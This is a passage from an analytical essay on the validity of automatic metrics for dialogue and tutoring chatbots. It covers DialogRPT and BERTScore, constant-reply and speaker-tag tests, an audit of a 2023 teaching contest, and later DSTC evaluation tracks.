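| PersonaChat | Simple chatbots | 0.122 (n.s.) | −0.083 (n.s.) |
| Twitter | Simple chatbots | 0.337 | 0.155 |
| ConvAI2 | Better chatbots | 0.224 | 0.158 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Better chatbots | 0.033 (n.s.) | 0.203 |
| DailyDialog, first set | Better chatbots | 0.100 (n.s.) | 0.037 (n.s.) |
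| DailyDialog, second set | Simple chatbots | – | 0.332 |
| DailyDialog, third set | Simple chatbots and people | – | 0.533 |
| FED | Leading chatbots of 2020 | – | −0.086 (n.s.) |

Most of these sets have a few hundred replies. With 300 replies, chance moves a correlation by about 0.11 in either direction, too little to explain DialogRPT's range of −0.086 to 0.533.

The three DailyDialog rows are the most informative because their conversations come from the same collection. DialogRPT looks useless on the first set and fairly good on the third. A likely reason is that the third set mixes human replies with a weak chatbot's, so a metric can get a high correlation there just by telling the two apart. The raters' instructions may also have mattered, since raters of the second set were asked to judge only whether a reply was coherent with its context.

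Metrics also tended to do best on data from their own designers. HolisticEval, which combines scores for qualities such as coherence and fluency, had a correlation of 0.764 on the DailyDialog set released with it but −0.123 on Topical-Chat. ADEM's correlation was 0.43 in its designers' test, but in this study it was significant on only one of six sets, where it was 0.118.

A metric that ranks single replies well may still rank whole systems poorly, and a contest has to rank systems. BERTScore had the highest reply-level correlation of any metric on the Twitter data. But when Yeh and colleagues averaged its scores for each of the 11 chatbots, the Spearman correlation with the chatbots' average human ratings was 0.265, which is not significant. The Pearson correlation was higher, at 0.671. Two of the other datasets contain only two chatbots each, so a system-level correlation there has to be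 +1 or −1, and BERTScore got +1 on one and −1 on the other.

Tack and colleagues consulted this study when they chose metrics for the 2023 contest. The study found four metrics best for single replies (USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H), and neither BERTScore nor DialogRPT is among them.

Some of the variation comes from the human ratings. In test theory, the reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that isn't random error. Random error limits the correlation that any metric can reach:

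$$\text{highest possible correlation} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of the ratings}}$$

If half the variance in human ratings is error, even a perfect metric will correlate with them at only about 0.71. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement between crowdworkers was near random until the study used workers who had done similar tasks before.

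*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) argues that human evaluation itself needs validating, by checking whether raters agree, whether their ratings can distinguish between chatbots, and whether each rated quality adds information that the others don't. The paper's method replaces ratings from 1 to 5 with yes/no questions about behaviour, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself. Annotators first practise on three conversations with known answers, and those who make too many mistakes on the last one can't take part.

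Systematic error in the human ratings is worse than random error, because it can raise a metric's correlation with them. Some raters in the 2023 contest disliked typos, so a metric that penalised typos would have agreed better with those raters without measuring teaching any better.

### Tests that need no human ratings

Trivial baselines suggest another kind of test. The researcher decides how a particular change to a reply should affect its score, if at all, then makes the change and checks whether the score behaves as expected.

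The simplest test is to give the same reply in every context. Researchers could score a few dozen such replies and publish the highest average as a baseline. A chatbot that scores below the baseline may still be good, but its score is not evidence that it uses the conversation. The replies should be varied, because a metric can score some constant replies low and others high, as ADEM did.

A constant reply can deserve a high score, so a high floor doesn't always mean that the metric is at fault. In the 2025 tutoring contest, Kochmar and colleagues used only conversations in which the student had made a mistake. A tutor who always answered "It seems like there's a small mistake in your solution" would be right every time, and ought to do well on mistake identification. The weakness is in the test set, which has no students with correct answers. The same reply should do worse on the contest's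 other three measures, because it never locates the mistake, gives guidance or tells the student what to do next. When it is unclear whether a constant reply deserves its score, people can rate it in a sample of the contexts. In the language lessons, they would rate "Hello" very low but might rate "Yes, good!" quite high.

We learn less about a metric when a constant reply scores low than when it scores high. For example, a metric that counted the words a reply shares with the previous turn would give "Hello" almost nothing, but it would give full marks to a copy of that turn. The test also has a margin of error, so a constant reply that never beats the human reply in 100 conversations could still have a true success rate as high as 3%.

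Another test is to make a change that should not matter, such as adding a speaker tag or altering the line breaks, and measure how much the score changes. The result is most informative when compared with the score gaps between systems. If adding a tag changes the score by more than the difference between first and fifth place, the ranking can't be trusted until someone has checked the entries for tags. Researchers have to decide beforehand which changes are irrelevant, and they may disagree about cases such as spelling.

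A metric that gives every reply the same score would pass a test made up only of changes that shouldn't matter, so researchers also need to test changes that should lower the score. They can reverse the meaning of a good reply, for example by replacing "unplug it" with "plug it in", or shuffle the contexts so that each reply is paired with someone else's conversation. A drop after shuffling shows that the metric uses the context, though it may only be matching topics. Shuffling within a single lesson, where the topics are similar, would be a harder test.

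Shuffling also gives a simple correction that works with any metric. Let $s(c_i, r_i)$ be the score of reply $i$ in its own context, and let $\pi$ be the shuffle. The corrected score is the average gain from having the right context:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_i, r_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_{\pi(i)}, r_i)$$

For a constant reply, the two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so $G$ is exactly zero. If a speaker tag adds the same amount to every score, that amount also cancels. With a reference-based metric, shuffling the references has the same effect.

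The correction can undervalue good replies that suit many contexts. A teacher's "Yes, well done!" gains little from being paired with the right context, even when it is the best thing to say, while copying the previous turn could produce a large gain. $G$ is useful for checking whether a score depends on the conversation, but it would be a bad way to choose the best system.

A human reply is a useful comparison, though a chatbot's reply can deserve a higher score. A reference-based metric already uses one human reply as the reference, so the comparison requires a second.

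Publishing each component's score separately can reveal a fault that the combined score hides, as it did for "Hello" on DialogRPT. Others also need the metric's full configuration to repeat the other tests, although publishing it is not evidence that the metric is valid.

Passing every check in this section shows that a metric is free of some known faults, but does not prove that it measures good teaching. Mehri and colleagues suggest looking for evidence outside the conversation. For a tutoring system, researchers can test students before and after they use it to measure how much they learned. Predicting those gains would be much stronger evidence that a metric measures teaching than predicting crowdworkers' ratings.

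### An audit of the 2023 contest

The table applies these tests to the two scores that decided the 2023 ranking, using published results from the contest and related experiments.

| Test | BERTScore F1 | DialogRPT combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reply | Fails: "Hello" beat at least three of ten systems in Montevideo | Probably passes for "Hello", judging by its components |
| "teacher:" in front of each reply | Passes: 0.70 with and without | Fails: 0.36 became 0.47 |
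| Shuffled contexts | Fails by design, since the context is not an input | Mixed: human_vs_rand detects a random reply, updown hardly does |
| Reversed meaning | Fails in one published example | No published test |
| Human reply | Uninformative: 1.00 by definition | Below eight of ten entries, though raters also preferred three chatbots |
| Components | Published | Three of five published |
| Configuration | Published | Format of the context missing |

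BERTScore and DialogRPT fail on different tests, which is a reason to use both. But averaging their ranks doesn't cancel the faults, because a team could still move up the ranking by exploiting either metric's faults.

For BERTScore, the organisers published a code that identifies the encoder, the layer (the fifth), the software versions and the fact that idf weighting was not used. Anyone with the replies can reproduce those scores. The DialogRPT scores cannot be reproduced because the context format is missing.

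The speaker-tag prefix changed the combined score by about two thirds of the range across the other contest entries, which scored from 0.29 to 0.46. The only larger gaps were between NAISTeacher and the lowest-scoring entries, and NAISTeacher had used this same score to choose its replies. The organisers could have removed the tags from every entry before scoring, but that would not have helped with other formatting differences that nobody tested.

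The leaderboard also contains a milder version of the "Hello" result. TanTanLabs, which finished last, had a model that sometimes produced no output, and the team replaced those empty replies with "Alright". Its entry still ranked eighth on BERTScore precision, one place above NAISTeacher, which won the contest and the human evaluation. On recall, TanTanLabs scored clearly lower, with 0.60 against NAISTeacher's 0.71. The number of "Alright" replies is unknown, so the filler may not explain the entry's precision score, but precision was evidently not measuring what the raters valued.

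The organisers could have run most of this audit before the contest began. They had 305 development passages with the teachers' real replies, and scoring "Hello" or a prefixed copy of those replies requires no human raters.

### The objection that nobody submits "Hello"

A defender of these metrics could reply that the tests are unrealistic because serious teams don't enter constant replies. If validity depends on how people use a score, as Messick argued, a metric only has to rank the systems that people actually build. Some evidence supports this view. Without the prefix, DialogRPT put the three finalists and the teachers in the same order as the raters did. Someone certain that no reply had a speaker tag would also have good reason to choose the GPT-4o scoring method that agrees better with people.

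The objection holds only when the systems are similar and their developers have never seen the metric, which is rare in contests. According to Tack and colleagues, the teams in 2023 used the two metrics to optimise their systems before the deadline.

Choosing the best-scoring of several candidates makes a rare fault common. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's candidate replies have some flaw that the metric rewards with the top score. If a program generates ten candidates for each context and picks the highest, the chance that at least one has the flaw is:

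$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So 40% of the final replies would have a flaw that affects only 5% of the candidates. Training a system on a metric's score selects for high-scoring replies even more strongly, and has repeatedly produced systems that give fixed replies.

Metrics can also misjudge ordinary chatbots that nobody has tuned to them. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams built metrics to score students' conversations with six well-known chatbots. Every metric favoured Mistral's chatbot relative to the others, while the students ranked it much lower. The organisers call this strange and don't identify the cause. The problem affected the ranking of serious systems, and comparing the metrics only with each other would not have revealed it, because they all favoured the same chatbot.

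### What later contests have done

The contest with the Mistral result belongs to a long-running series, the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), whose eleventh edition, in 2023, included a task on robustness. The organisers paraphrased the test replies, or translated them into another language and back, and asked for metrics that still worked. This comes close to testing whether metrics ignore changes that should not matter, but Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues scored the task by Spearman correlation with human ratings. A metric could therefore add the same amount to every paraphrased reply's score without lowering its correlation, as in the second column of scores in the invented example. Comparing each reply's score before and after paraphrasing would have tested robustness directly.

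The twelfth edition, in 2025, required separate scores for ten qualities, such as empathy and relevance, as Mehri and colleagues had recommended. The test set had 120 conversations. The organisers' baseline, a small Llama model with a simple prompt, achieved the best result, with an average correlation of 0.168.

Even that figure is flattering. The organisers averaged the absolute values of the ten correlations, in case a team had scored some quality in reverse. A metric therefore got credit for a negative correlation, and all three systems had one for skill. Keeping the signs gives a different picture:

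| System | Average of absolute values | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| Team 1 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Team 2 | 0.136 | 0.090 |

The two teams change places. Reverse scoring can't explain all the negative values, because the baseline also had three, and its prompt asks for higher scores for better conversations. Testing a program that outputs random numbers would have exposed the problem. With 120 conversations, its average absolute correlation would be about 0.07, more than half of Team 2's, while its signed average would be about zero.

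The 2025 tutoring contest published a trivial baseline for every measure. For locating the mistake, giving guidance and making the next step clear, always choosing the most common label was right 49–58% of the time, compared with 71–77% for the best entries. The gap was much wider on macro F1, where the baseline scored 0.22–0.25 and the best entries scored 0.58–0.71. This is an improvement on 2023, when readers had no baseline to compare the entries with.

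But the baseline gives every reply the same label, so it tests the contest's scoring, not how the entries would treat a tutor who always said "Hello". The entries may also have used another shortcut, because the same nine tutors (seven language models and two kinds of human) appear in the development and test data. A program could learn that one tutor is usually bad, recognise its style and label its replies accordingly. In a separate task, the best entry correctly identified which tutor had written a reply 97% of the time. Testing on a tutor absent from the development data would show how much this shortcut matters.

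Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language-model benchmarks, which combine tasks with a scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared the models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", for instance by testing separately whether a required answer format affects the results, much like the speaker-tag test for dialogue metrics.

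*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) revisits two requirements from Cronbach and Meehl's time. Measures of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). DialogRPT did badly on the second requirement on DailyDialog, where its scores correlated far more strongly with reply length than with human ratings.

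The 2025 DSTC contest would be a good place to apply the first check. To measure skill, the baseline's prompt asked whether the chatbot showed "competence in the subject matter"; to measure talent, it only changed "competence" to "talent". The baseline's correlation with human ratings was −0.096 for skill and +0.096 for talent, both close enough to zero to be due to chance. Correlating the baseline's two scores with each other, and then doing the same for the students' two ratings, would show whether either set distinguishes skill from talent.
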